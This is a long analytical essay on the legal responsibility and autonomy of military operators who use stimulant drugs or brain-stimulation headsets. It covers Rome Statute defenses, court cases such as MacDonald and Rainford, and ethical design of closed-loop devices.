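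Some crimes also involve a value judgment, such as whether treatment was "inhumane". A conviction for these requires that the accused knew the basic facts and understood their social significance. An enhancement that altered moral feelings might interfere with that understanding. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think authorities would probably ban any such technique before soldiers used it. That prediction seems optimistic, since they also describe research on drugs that reduce fear and the formation of traumatic memories, and an army could introduce those as medicine.

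### The intoxication defense

Article 31(1)(b) of the Rome Statute sets out the intoxication defense, which requires the accused to have been intoxicated at the time of the act. Alcohol and drugs both count, but exhaustion alone does not. The text does not distinguish prescribed drugs from illegal ones. An operator who took amphetamine after thirty hours awake would therefore have to separate the drug's effects from those of fatigue, the same problem Schmidt's lawyers faced.

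The intoxication must also have destroyed the person's capacity either to appreciate the nature or unlawfulness of their conduct, or to control that conduct as the law requires. Weakening these capacities is not enough. A soldier who knows that shooting prisoners is illegal, and could stop, has no defense even if a drug made the shooting easier. The effects that researchers have measured at military doses, such as overconfidence and less systematic planning, are all partial impairments. Amphetamine psychosis could qualify, because someone with delusions may be unable to understand what they are doing.

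People lose the defense if they became intoxicated voluntarily and knew, or disregarded the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction as a result. Choosing to take the drug does not by itself rule out the defense. A pilot who has taken go pills on twenty missions without trouble has no reason to think that the next pill will probably lead to a war crime. Legal scholars disagree about whether "disregarded the risk" covers ordinary carelessness or only people who saw the risk and accepted it. On either reading, a soldier who takes a drug to work up the courage for a massacre cannot use the defense.

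### Is a pill taken under pressure voluntary?

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner doubt that taking an enhancement drug can be truly voluntary in a military hierarchy, when a mission's success or someone's survival may depend on it. They point out that the US Air Force warned pilots in its consent form that they might be grounded if they refused to carry the pills.

The Statute does not define "voluntarily". Its separate defense of duress requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm, so the threat of losing a place on a mission would not qualify. But the drafters did not repeat that requirement in the paragraph on intoxication, so judges could decide that milder pressure makes intoxication involuntary. Some national laws are more explicit. Sudan's Criminal Act of 1991, which CJAD's *Intoxication* quotes, excuses people who took a drug under coercion, out of necessity, or without knowing what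 it was. A pilot who took a drug to avoid falling asleep alone in an F-16, hours from the nearest base, could plausibly claim necessity.

Taking a pill under a direct order should count as involuntary, since a soldier who disobeys risks punishment. It is harder to say whether pressure on a pilot's career also makes taking it involuntary, and judges would probably want to know what had happened to others who refused. In many cases they would not need to decide this, because even a pilot who took the drug voluntarily would keep the defense unless they had known or disregarded the risk of committing a crime.

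### How US courts treat prescribed drugs

The United States has not joined the ICC, and its operators would normally face a court-martial. The nearest precedent for a military-issued drug is *United States v. MacDonald*, which the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces decided in 2014. In April 2008 an Army doctor prescribed Chantix, which helps people stop smoking, to George MacDonald, an 18-year-old private. A month later MacDonald stabbed to death a sleeping recruit he had never met. The US drug regulator had already warned of aggressive and erratic behavior in people taking Chantix, and it issued its third warning in six months two days before the killing.

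The trial judge refused to instruct the panel, the military equivalent of a jury, on involuntary intoxication as a separate defense, and the panel convicted MacDonald of premeditated murder. The appeals court reversed the decision. A defendant who pleads involuntary intoxication has to prove only that the intoxicant left them unable to appreciate what they were doing or that it was wrong, while an insanity defense requires proof of a severe mental disease or defect. In a court-martial, the defendant must prove involuntary intoxication by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

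The court did not find that Chantix caused the killing. MacDonald had also sought the drug for his own health, whereas a pilot takes a go pill for the mission. That difference may help the pilot, who has a better claim to have acted under pressure.

*United States v. Rainford* (2025), a civilian case in the Tenth Circuit, concerned amphetamine itself. Robert Rainford, a truck driver in Oklahoma, was taking 120 milligrams a day of Adderall, an amphetamine medicine. His doctor had prescribed that dose, which was twice the recommended maximum. In December 2021 he shot his neighbor ten times because he falsely believed the man had molested his daughter. A government psychologist concluded that the prescription had made him psychotic. Prosecutors argued that he had abused the drug and might have taken methamphetamine that day. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder, but the federal appeals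 court ordered a new trial in December 2025 because the judge had misdescribed the defense.

The Tenth Circuit traced the involuntary intoxication defense back to the English jurist Matthew Hale, who excused people whose madness came from "the unskilfulness of his physician". The court recognizes four kinds of involuntary intoxication: those caused by another person's force or fraud, an innocent mistake, a medical susceptibility the accused did not know about, or an unexpected reaction to a prescribed drug. A pilot with amphetamine psychosis could rely on the last, and possibly on unknown susceptibility.

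The trial judge had told jurors that Rainford had no defense if he knew, or should have known, of Adderall's "possible intoxicating effects". The appeals court rejected this standard because almost any warning label would meet it. The test is whether the person knew about the particular kind of effect. The court relied on a 1915 case, in which judges reasoned that a patient who has read that a sedative may cause unconsciousness has not been warned about violent frenzy.

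By this reasoning, an air force consent form for stimulants that mentions insomnia and restlessness would not prevent a pilot from pleading that the drug caused delusions. A trial dose on the ground gives better warning, but only of effects the pilot notices. In *United States v. Hensler* (1996), according to NIMJ's *United States v. Rainford*, the top military court allowed the defense for the first offense a service member committed after mixing alcohol with several drugs, but not for later ones, because by then she knew how the mixture affected her.

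Knowledge was also at issue in a 2025 case involving the sleeping pill Ambien, in which the same court upheld a service member's guilty plea to reckless driving. Judge Johnson, who dissented in part, found no evidence that the service member knew the pill could make people drive in their sleep. Air forces issue sleeping pills as well as stimulants, so the question of what a user knew about a drug's effects could arise again.

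Neither *MacDonald* nor *Rainford* would help most pilots. A pilot who took 10 milligrams of dextroamphetamine every four hours on a ten-hour mission would take 30 milligrams at most, a quarter of Rainford's daily prescription. Rainford's jurors also heard that intoxication is not enough if it merely "clouds reason and judgment", and neither side disputed this on appeal. Schmidt's expert described an impairment of about that degree, which probably would not have given Schmidt a complete defense.

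Courts-martial apply a different rule to voluntary intoxication. Under the rule Senior Judge Strickland quoted in a 1992 opinion, it is not a defense, but evidence of it can raise a reasonable doubt about actual knowledge, specific intent, willfulness or premeditation. UCMJ Defense's *Voluntary Intoxication as a Criminal Defense Under Military Law*, a page from a defense lawyers' site, adds that the accused need not have lost all mental capacity, but that the rule does not help against a charge of unpremeditated murder. This is more generous than the ICC's rule because partial impairment can defeat a charge, but stricter because voluntary intoxication never excuses anyone by itself. The ICC denies the defense to voluntarily intoxicated people only if they knew or disregarded the risk that they would commit a crime. In courts-martial, unforeseen effects can make intoxication involuntary even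 if the person chose to take the drug. The defense of involuntary intoxication was open to MacDonald and, for her first offense, to Hensler, although both chose to take their drugs.

### Can a device count as intoxication?

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner read "intoxication" as covering only substances that enter the body from outside, and a headset introduces no substance. They suggest that a court could extend the defense by analogy to a brain–machine interface that has the same effect as an intoxicant. But they would exclude an enhancement that makes the body release more of its own adrenaline or other neurochemicals. Brain stimulation is hard to classify under this reading because the current comes from outside but works by changing the brain's own activity.

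The operator could instead plead a mental disease or defect under Article 31(1)(a). As with intoxication, the condition must have destroyed the person's capacity, but there is no exception for people who brought it on themselves. A soldier who volunteered for a risky implant would therefore do better to plead a defect than intoxication. Judges may be reluctant to call a brain defective if it returns to normal when the device is off. Lasting damage from an implant would fit the wording better.

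A third possibility is automatism, in which a person's body moves without their control, as in a seizure. Article 31(1) does not list it, but a person who did not control the movement did not intend it, and Article 31(3) lets judges consider grounds from other applicable law. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner give the example of a soldier whose hacked implant controls their exoskeleton. They also describe a University of Washington experiment in which one researcher sent signals over the internet to move the hand of a colleague across campus. If the hand had been on a trigger and the signal could overpower a decision not to move, the colleague would not have intended the shot. Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that neurostimulation or an exoskeleton could pass control to a third party, through hacking or by accident.

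| Defense | What the device must have done | Effect of agreeing to use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intoxication | Destroyed the capacity to appreciate or control conduct | Bars the defense if the operator knew or disregarded the risk of a crime | A current is not a substance |
| Mental disease or defect | Destroyed the same capacity | None under the text of the Statute | The effect may stop when the device does |
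| Automatism | Moved the body, or prevented the operator from controlling it | Unclear; foreseeing the risk could count against the operator | Does not cover influence on judgment |

A device that made an operator slightly less hesitant would not satisfy any of these tests. The operator would still control the button and know what pressing it meant. Lawyers could more easily defend an operator if a hacker took control of their finger than if a headset gradually shifted their judgment, although the second case seems more likely with the stimulation that armies are now testing. A reactive BCI, which might fire a weapon before the operator was aware of the target, does not fit neatly into any of these defenses, because the operator's body need not move.

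### Reduced capacity and the sentence

An impairment that falls short of a defense can still affect the punishment. In the Čelebići case, Esad Landžo, a guard at the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, argued that diminished mental responsibility should be a complete defense. Appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2001 that it could reduce a sentence but not lead to an acquittal, and that the accused must show the condition was more likely than not present. IRMCT's *Diminished mental responsibility*, an entry in the tribunals' case-law database, reproduces the passage. The ICC's rules also list "substantially diminished mental capacity" as a mitigating circumstance. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner expect arguments about enhancement to succeed more often at sentencing than as full defenses.

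How the accused became impaired also matters. Zoran Žigić, who abused detainees at camps in northwestern Bosnia, asked the tribunal for a lighter sentence because he had been drinking heavily. His defense also raised drug use. According to IWPR's *Courtside*, a surgeon who had treated Žigić's badly infected hand testified that Žigić could have beaten people with it only on drugs that dulled pain and stimulated aggression. In *Kvočka*, the case against Žigić and others, the trial judges refused to treat his intoxication as a reason to reduce his sentence. IRMCT's *Voluntary intoxication* quotes their holding that intoxication could mitigate a crime if someone had forced or coerced the accused into it, but not if the accused had become intoxicated intentionally. The judges also considered deliberate intoxication an aggravating factor where violence is normal and people carry weapons.

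A pill that a commander ordered a soldier to take could therefore be a reason for a shorter sentence, even though the same dose taken without an order might be a reason for a longer one.

Joel Zivot, a physician at Emory University, would go further than the tribunal. In a July 2026 JURIST article, *War Crimes Committed on Stimulants Deserve Harsher Punishment Under International Law*, he proposed that the ICC treat fighting on amphetamine-type stimulants as an aggravating circumstance in any war crime. He also suggested a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which he acknowledged would take much longer. His examples include the 35 million tablets of the methamphetamine Pervitin that the German army ordered before invading France in 1940, and Captagon, another stimulant, which Israeli media said was found on Hamas fighters after the attack of 7 October 2023.

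Zivot makes a reasonable case for punishing people who use drugs to prepare for atrocities, but his proposal is too broad. His medical argument concerns acute methamphetamine intoxication, which differs greatly from the effects of a supervised 10-milligram dose of dextroamphetamine. He doesn't compare how often drugged and undrugged soldiers commit crimes. The proposal also makes no exception for soldiers who took a drug under orders, so it could lengthen their sentences, even though the Yugoslavia tribunal thought such orders might justify shorter ones. Longer sentences would make more sense for the leaders who hand out the drugs.

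### Does enhancement bring higher duties?

Some philosophers have argued that people whose abilities improve also acquire greater responsibilities. The rule on precautions gives this argument some support in targeting, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. If augmented vision lets an operator tell a hoe from a rifle at five kilometers, checking carefully at that distance becomes feasible, and the operator has less excuse for not doing it.

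This argument is persuasive when the operator actually has the extra ability. It is weaker if a court assumes that anyone who took modafinil was more capable, since people respond very differently to the drug and it may make some overrate their performance. A fair standard would consider what the individual operator could do at the time and what they knew about the drug. Someone who had learned in training that modafinil made them overconfident could reasonably have a duty to double-check their judgments.

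Operators should not be assumed to have a duty to take modafinil. The right to refuse it would mean little if they could be blamed for a lapse it might have prevented. A tired operator's clearer duty is to report the fatigue, and the commander's is to act on the report.

In *Are All Soldiers Created Equal?* (2021), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky argued that the law should let states treat an enhanced soldier better because of particular vulnerabilities, but not more harshly because of greater abilities. He disagrees with Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, who think that depriving a detainee of sleep would probably not be inhuman treatment if an enhancement had reduced the detainee's need for it. As a historical warning, he cites Britain's defense of expanding bullets in 1899, when its delegate claimed that "savages" kept advancing after wounds that would stop a European soldier.

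Shereshevsky's principle protects soldiers from the states that fight or detain them, so it does not rule out expecting more of an enhanced operator under a duty of care, which protects civilians from soldiers. His concern about abuse is still relevant, because an army could issue an unreliable device and then blame operators for failing to perform at the level described in the manual.

### Who answers if the operator does not?

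A commander who drugged soldiers so that they would kill civilians could not escape liability by pointing to their intoxication. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is not criminally responsible.

Careless commanders are harder to prosecute. Under Article 28, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. The rule applies only if the forces committed a crime. If a tired operator honestly mistook a farmer for a fighter, there may be no war crime for the commander to answer for, even if the commander caused the fatigue. If the operator had the required intent but was excused because of psychosis, prosecutors could argue that the crime still took place and that the excuse covers only the operator. *Neurotechnology &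 the law* (Lloyd and Lambert, 2026) lists command responsibility among the principles that military neurotechnology makes hard to apply.

The person who prescribed the drug is less likely to be prosecuted at the ICC. Under Article 25, someone who assists a crime is normally liable only if they did so for the purpose of facilitating it, and a flight surgeon who prescribes too much amphetamine has no such purpose. National proceedings for negligence are more likely. One of Rainford's experts blamed the doctor, who had exceeded the recommended dose and continued the prescription after signs of psychosis appeared.

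A state can be responsible even if no one is guilty of a crime. Article 25(4) does not affect state responsibility, and a state is responsible for the official acts of its armed forces even when soldiers disobey instructions. Most breaches do not depend on a soldier's intent, but genocide does. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner point out that the state's breach might be impossible to establish if an enhancement had destroyed soldiers' capacity to form that intent. The state would then benefit from having harmed its own soldiers, unless judges could find the intent in the officials who planned the operation.

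A country that supplied the enhancement to another army would be even harder to hold responsible. It would be responsible only if it knew which specific abuses the recipient was going to commit, not just that the technology was dangerous.

### A stimulant case and a stimulation case

Suppose an operator takes 10 milligrams of dextroamphetamine after thirty hours awake, because the squadron commander has said anyone who refuses will lose their place. A farmer carrying a hoe walks toward a truck. The operator mistakes the hoe for a rifle and approves a strike. The ICC would probably have no case against the operator, because the operator did not know the man was a civilian. A national court could still consider negligence, and should ask why the commander kept an exhausted person on duty.

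If the operator recognizes the farmer and kills him out of anger, prosecutors can prove intent and knowledge. Irritability from the drug would not be a defense, because the operator could still tell right from wrong and hold back. The commander's threat might reduce the sentence under the reasoning in *Kvočka*, whereas Zivot's proposal would increase it. The operator would have a full defense only in a rarer case, such as a psychosis in which he believed the farmer was giving orders through the headphones and could no longer understand that killing him was wrong. If earlier doses had caused no trouble and nobody had warned of delusions, choosing to take the pill should not bar that defense.

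Suppose that a rested operator wears a headset that secretly stimulates the brain, and a fault triples the current just as a child appears beside the truck. If the current jerks the operator's thumb onto the button, the operator has a strong claim of automatism. If it dulls the operator's reluctance, and the operator sees the child and approves the strike anyway, the claim is much weaker. Voluntariness would not bar the defense, because the operator did not consent to the current, but the operator would still have to prove that the current destroyed the capacity for control. Otherwise, the stimulation could only reduce the sentence.

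In either version, the outcome may depend on records that the air force or the manufacturer holds. MacDonald had similar trouble with Chantix. A military laboratory found none in his samples, but a private one, using data from the manufacturer, Pfizer, found the drug in his urine a year later. When his lawyers demanded Pfizer's clinical trial data and reports of side effects, the trial judge blocked the request. The Army's appeals court later ruled that this was an error.

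## Who decides when a device steers the operator's brain or attention?

Secretly running a constant current through an operator's headset wrongs the operator, but telling the operator about it would correct much of that wrong. A closed-loop device is harder to judge because it keeps adjusting to the operator's state, so an operator can know how it works and still not know what it did in the ten seconds before a strike. Whether the decision remains the operator's own depends on what the device changed and whether the operator could have found out in time.

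### From brain signal to response

Doctors already use closed-loop devices, which commonly monitor signals from the body, process them with an algorithm and adjust their output in real time (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025, *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*). Responsive neurostimulation, a treatment for epilepsy, detects abnormal electrical activity in the brain and stimulates the area to stop a seizure. The review *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports that patients in the main long-term study had about 44% fewer seizures after one year and about 75% fewer by the ninth year.

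A version for the operator watching the truck beside the farmhouse could work much the same way. Electrodes in the headset record electrical activity at the scalp, along with noise from blinking, tense muscles and nearby equipment. Software removes what noise it can and measures features of the signal, such as the strength of a particular rhythm. It compares these with earlier recordings of the same operator when rested and when overloaded, and estimates, say, an 80% probability that the operator is overloaded. It is programmed to act on any estimate above 70%, for example by hiding less urgent messages. It then measures again and restores the messages if the estimate has fallen.

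People make the important choices in this loop beforehand, when they define overload, set the threshold and pick the response. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease shows how difficult such choices can be. Electrodes deep in the brain record a rhythm called beta, and the device raises the current when beta is strong and lowers it when beta is weak. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* describes eight patients who tried a commercial version at home. Six chose to keep it, but they knew which mode they were using, so expectation may have influenced their choice. The clinicians had trouble choosing the signal and the thresholds, and interference sometimes made the device adapt wrongly. A headset in a vibrating aircraft would pick up more interference.

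Even a headset that detects overload fairly accurately would often intervene at the wrong moment. Suppose an operator is overloaded 5% of the time, and the headset catches 90% of those moments but raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 readings, it would flag 45 of the 50 overloaded moments and 95 of the 950 normal ones. About two-thirds of its interventions would affect an operator who was not overloaded.

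It is also unclear which states a device should correct. Nobody wants a seizure, but anxiety before a strike may be a good reason to look again. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that one brain rhythm tracked passing anxiety in people with depression, and that researchers are exploring such signals for closed-loop stimulation. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* summarizes another study, in which a rhythm in the amygdala rose when people with post-traumatic stress had symptoms, but also when they looked at upsetting pictures. A device that suppressed that rhythm in an operator might also suppress an appropriate reaction to seeing a child near the target.

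Military projects have so far developed monitoring and stimulation separately. *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* (Kamienski) describes headphones that track attention for the US Air Force and a helmet system for monitoring helicopter pilots. Kamienski expects developers to add stimulation next. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports that Navy SEALs tested a commercial stimulation headset at five sites. It was not a closed-loop device, but developers could link one like it to software that reads brain activity. *Improving interference control without conflict exposure* (Zeng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports a test, at a Chinese military medical university, of closed-loop brain training meant to help people ignore distracting information. The researchers gave 20 people real feedback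 and 25 a sham version. The ability to ignore distractions would be useful to an operator unless it led them to overlook a civilian.

### Warning, filtering, prompting and stimulating

Once a headset has classified an operator as overloaded, its designers could have it respond in very different ways.

| Response | Example | What the operator keeps | What the operator may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A light means "you may be overloaded" | All the evidence and the choice of what to do | A moment's attention, and trust after false alarms |
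| Filtering | Low-priority messages disappear | The choice, based on what remains | Evidence the operator doesn't know is missing |
| Prompting | The screen suggests approving, or checking again | All the evidence and the final choice | Some control over which option comes to mind first |
| Stimulating | A current sharpens attention or reduces distress | All the evidence and the button | The reaction they would otherwise have had |

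A warning leaves the operator the most discretion to slow down, call a colleague or decide that the headset is wrong. A prompt leaves the formal choice to the operator but can strongly influence it. Kamienski cites an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time. A prompt such as "Approve?" pushes a hurried operator toward the strike, while "Who else has used this truck today?" directs the operator back to the evidence.

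Filtering and stimulation are more troubling because the operator may have nothing to question or reject. A filter changes the evidence the operator sees, but someone can at least recover a missing message later. Stimulation changes the operator who weighs that evidence. If it narrowed the operator's attention, they could have missed a child who was on the screen all along, and the recording would show nothing wrong.

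### Does an unnoticed intervention take away authorship?

The case against these devices is that they make the operator something less than the author of the decision. One can set it out in steps:

1. A decision is fully the operator's own only if the operator could accept or reject the influences that shaped it.
2. Nobody can accept or reject an influence without noticing it.
3. The device changes what the operator sees, considers or feels without the operator noticing.
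4. That change affects the decision.
5. The decision is therefore not fully the operator's own.

Kamienski makes a similar argument. He accepts that these devices cannot implant motives or goals, but thinks they could leave soldiers with less understanding of their own choices and less control over them. He compares the effect to autocorrect, which fixes typing errors but sometimes changes the meaning before the writer notices.

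The second premise is too strong because it would mean that people who drink coffee also lose authorship of their decisions. They know that they are more awake, but they don't notice every way coffee changes their attention. Kamienski distinguishes caffeine from a neural interface because people usually feel caffeine's effects. That is only partly true of stimulants. How sleepy the Belgian student pilots felt was a poor guide to how much modafinil had improved their reactions.

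Military training also steers attention without the soldier noticing. A soldier who has learned to look at people's hands before their faces may no longer be aware of doing it. But the soldier remembers the training, can describe the habit and can try to change it. The habit also stays much the same from day to day, which gives the soldier time to discover when it causes mistakes.

A commander's advice is easier to notice than a device's influence on the brain or attention, and the operator can ask for reasons or disagree. Information the commander leaves out is harder to notice or question, but withholding it does not by itself make the decision someone else's. The planners at Tarnak Farm left Schmidt with a false picture of the situation, but most people would still say that he made the decision.

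Ordinary displays also filter what operators see. Every map omits most of the landscape, and designers use color to draw the eye to some things and away from others. A map omits the same things every time, so operators can learn what is missing, and other people can inspect the map before anyone relies on it.

These cases suggest a weaker second premise, that operators must be able to learn what kind of influence a device has and which way it pushes them, and to check for that influence when a decision depends on it. Coffee, drill and ordinary maps can meet that standard, and so could a headset that kept a drowsy operator alert within limits the operator had already tried. A headset that rearranged the display according to the operator's brain activity would meet it less easily, because the operator might look at the same farmhouse twice and be shown different things, and could not learn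 what the display left out.

Even when the argument succeeds, the strike is not an accident. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, points out that a brainwashed person still acts intentionally and can plan. An operator under hidden influence may likewise intend to destroy the truck without the choice being fully their own.

### What people with brain stimulators say

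Patients with deep brain stimulation (DBS) provide the best evidence of what it is like to live with such influences. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen area of the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. The comparison with a healthy operator is imperfect because all of these patients are ill and most of their devices stimulate continuously without adjusting themselves.

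*I Miss Being Me* (Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 17 Australian patients with Parkinson's. Thirteen had felt that the illness intruded on their lives, and eight of those said they had at times felt estranged from themselves since the operation. The other five gave unclear answers. None of the four who had not felt alienated by the illness reported estrangement. The researchers concluded that alienation before surgery was associated with estrangement after it. But they interviewed patients one to six years after surgery, so later experiences may have affected how patients described their earlier feelings.

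For some patients, estrangement meant losing control. One woman became impulsive and manic and attempted suicide, and her children said they did not recognize her. More often, estrangement accompanied recovery. Another woman felt so strong that she tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. She had overestimated her abilities, as people on modafinil overestimated their performance in one experiment. A weapon operator who made a similar error could hurt someone else.

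One patient's story is especially relevant to closed-loop devices. After clinicians turned up her stimulation, she set off on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. She knew that she was not herself and could not stop, but she knew about the new setting: "I knew what it was, so I knew it was fixable." Drugs, she said, "creep up on you". Kamienski contrasts drugs, which people feel, with devices, which they don't, but her experience was the reverse. Knowing about the change let her identify the cause and have it corrected, although it did not give her control at the time.

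Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder reported more positive experiences. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 of them between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. Thirteen felt more like themselves, four felt unchanged as people, and one felt less like herself. Many were also having therapy, which probably contributed to these changes.

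One of the 13, whom the researchers call Adrian, lost about 95% of his compulsions. A few minutes after the stimulation began, someone asked whether he had noticed that he had changed completely. He noticed only when he thought about it. Adrian believes he became the man he would have been without the disorder. His wife was glad that he suffered less but felt that he was not the man she had married.

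Patients and their relatives disagree about such changes often enough that it is unsafe to rely on self-reports. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 patients with Parkinson's whose relatives found them less thoughtful and more impulsive three months after surgery, but the patients reported no such change. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues asked 17 deep brain stimulation patients in Sweden and Denmark, and their relatives, to look back on changes since treatment. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, but seven relatives thought the patient had become less so. Relatives can be wrong too, especially if they had grown used to looking after someone who no longer needs it.

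*Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (Meyer, Albares and colleagues, 2026) reports a behavioral experiment on 19 patients with Parkinson's. They were tested on two consecutive days, once with stimulation on and once with it off, in random order. Patients had to press a button as fast as possible when they saw a diamond and do nothing when they saw a cross. Stimulation made them faster, but they wrongly pressed for 9.3% of the crosses, compared with 7.1% without it. Thirteen patients made more of these errors with stimulation, five made fewer and one made the same number.

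That is about two extra errors per hundred crosses, in people whose illness makes it hard to start a movement. This result doesn't justify predicting the same effect in a healthy operator with a headset. But the researchers traced both the faster responses and the extra errors to the same brain circuit, and warn that the settings that best help patients start moving may also make them impulsive. Anyone designing a stimulator to speed up operators should test whether they can still withhold a response.

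### Have ethicists exaggerated?

Critics, including the researcher who led the Australian interviews, think much of the literature makes too much of a few striking cases. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argued that the idea of DBS changing people's personality and autonomy had become an unchallenged narrative with very little first-hand research to support it. First-hand research was still scarce in 2025. Of the 77 texts in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

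Critics also doubt that the current causes the changes people report. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out that Parkinson's affects brain regions involved in emotion and judgment. The drugs used to treat it can also make people impulsive. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) list the lack of randomized trials among the general weaknesses of this research.

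*Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 Parkinson's patients treated with deep brain stimulation (DBS) and drugs, 23 treated only with drugs, and 23 people without Parkinson's. Of five personality traits, the two patient groups differed only in extraversion, which was lower in the DBS group. This supports the critics only weakly, because the study had no measurements from before surgery and the DBS group had been ill for about twice as long.

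*Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery* describes transformative personality changes as rare and argues that surgery usually restores autonomy by relieving symptoms that had overridden the patient's own intentions. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers before and after treatment. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness.

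The critics are probably right that dramatic changes are uncommon, and the cases of the man who married and the woman with the pool table are no basis for predicting how often operators would feel estranged. But the argument about authorship requires only that stimulation can change behavior without the person noticing, and Adrian's first few minutes suggest that it can. Patients who say they feel "more myself" shouldn't reassure armies much either, because a rested, healthy operator has no illness for the device to relieve and may not feel the same way.

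There is hardly any evidence either way for closed-loop devices. Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies and found that none evaluated effects on patients' identity and only one included a dedicated ethical assessment.

### Does consent in advance cover each intervention?

An operator might get a full explanation of the headset at the start of a tour, agree to wear it, and never hear about it again. Kamienski thinks this leaves a gap, because someone can agree to use a device without understanding how it influences them from moment to moment.

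The gap need not rule out meaningful control, since people reasonably give up control over details. A patient who agrees to an anesthetic does not approve each change in the dose. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 52 patients with Parkinson's from before surgery until six months afterwards. They came to feel more in control of their lives and to want less control over the stimulator. Evidently, people can feel in charge of their lives while leaving the settings to someone else, at least when the device is treating tremor and stiffness.

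However, a patient who consents to anesthesia for one operation has not consented to a different one. Similarly, an operator who agreed to stimulation for drowsiness has not agreed to stimulation that reduces distress at the sight of a child. Advance consent is most convincing when it specifies which states the device will respond to, how it may respond, and within what limits. If the software learns from the operator's brain activity and changes its own rules, the original consent gradually stops covering what the device does, and someone has to ask the operator for consent again.

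When an operator is asked again, the device may have influenced the answer. De Haan and colleagues compare this to alcohol, since drunk people seldom see their state as a problem. A headset that made an operator less inclined to worry would also reduce any worry about the headset itself. It would be better to ask after a few days without the device, and to ask colleagues as well. Before the first use, the operator could also write down what would count as an unacceptable change.

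*Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* argues that asking patients only whether they like a change gives a superficial understanding of why it matters to them. An operator may like a headset that makes night shifts easier, but it is more useful to ask whether, after seeing what the headset did, they still stand by the decisions they made while wearing it.

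### A filter and a vegetable truck

Suppose the headset classifies the operator as overloaded 12 seconds into the 40-second window and hides three messages. Two are about the weather and a radio frequency. The third is a three-hour-old note from a patrol that saw the same truck delivering vegetables to a market. The filter ranks messages by age and by how closely they match the current task, so an old note about vegetables scores low. The truck belongs to a farmer, but the operator sees the software's military label, no people nearby and an uncluttered screen, and approves the strike.

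The operator's reasoning may have been excellent. They would have held fire if they had been shown the note, so their capacity to respond to reasons was intact. But the system as a whole failed to track a fact that should have stopped the attack. The operator could have vetoed the strike at any moment but saw no reason to, and another look at the screen would have shown the same tidy picture. They endorsed the decision at the time but would withdraw their endorsement on learning about the note.

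Richter argues that people can delegate operational and strategic tasks to technical systems without giving up moral autonomy. Here, sorting messages, which looks like an operational task, determined whether the operator had the fact that the legal judgment depended on. Whoever wrote the ranking rule therefore had more influence over the strike than they probably realized.

Experience of using the filter would not have been enough to show the operator in advance that it was unsafe, because an operator notices the quieter screen but never sees the mistakes. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose that only four of the messages arriving in a month concern civilian use of a target, and that the filter hides 600 messages, including three of those four. Then 597 of the 600 hidden messages, or 99.5%, were safe to hide, but the filter has removed 75% of the messages that could have prevented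 an unlawful strike.

To judge the filter, the operator needs information from outside it. Trainers could replay old missions with the filter on and off, or plant civilian cues and count how many reach the screen. They should then show the operator what was missing. That lets the operator endorse or reject the filter based on evidence, rather than relying on the manual and trusting the people who tested it.

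### Designs an operator could endorse

The simplest safeguard is to signal every intervention to the operator. A small light could show when the headset is filtering or stimulating, and in which direction. Noticing the signal takes some attention, which an overloaded operator has little of, so the signal has to be very simple.

Filters should show operators when something has been hidden. A notice saying "3 messages hidden", with a button to restore them, would have given the operator a chance to find the patrol's note. Designers could also exempt some information from filtering, including anything about civilians, friendly troops or doubts over a target's label. That exemption depends on software recognizing that a note about vegetables concerns civilian use, so it should not be the only protection. A stricter design would restore everything the filter had hidden before accepting an approval.

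Prompts are easier to justify when they direct the operator back to the evidence and explain the suggestion. Stimulation needs tighter limits because nobody can restore what it takes away. The operator should have tried each setting in training, and the headset should not change the current during a strike decision. Using stimulation to reduce hesitation or distress about killing would be especially hard to justify, since those feelings may be how the operator notices that something is wrong.

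The operator also needs an off switch, and a commander who will accept slower work when the device is off. Finally, the device should keep a log. Gielas suggested recording soldiers' mental states as evidence for later inquiries, but that record alone could make a mistake caused by the device's hidden filtering look like the operator's own. The log should also show what the device hid, suggested or stimulated, and under whose settings. Someone other than the manufacturer and the squadron should hold a copy.

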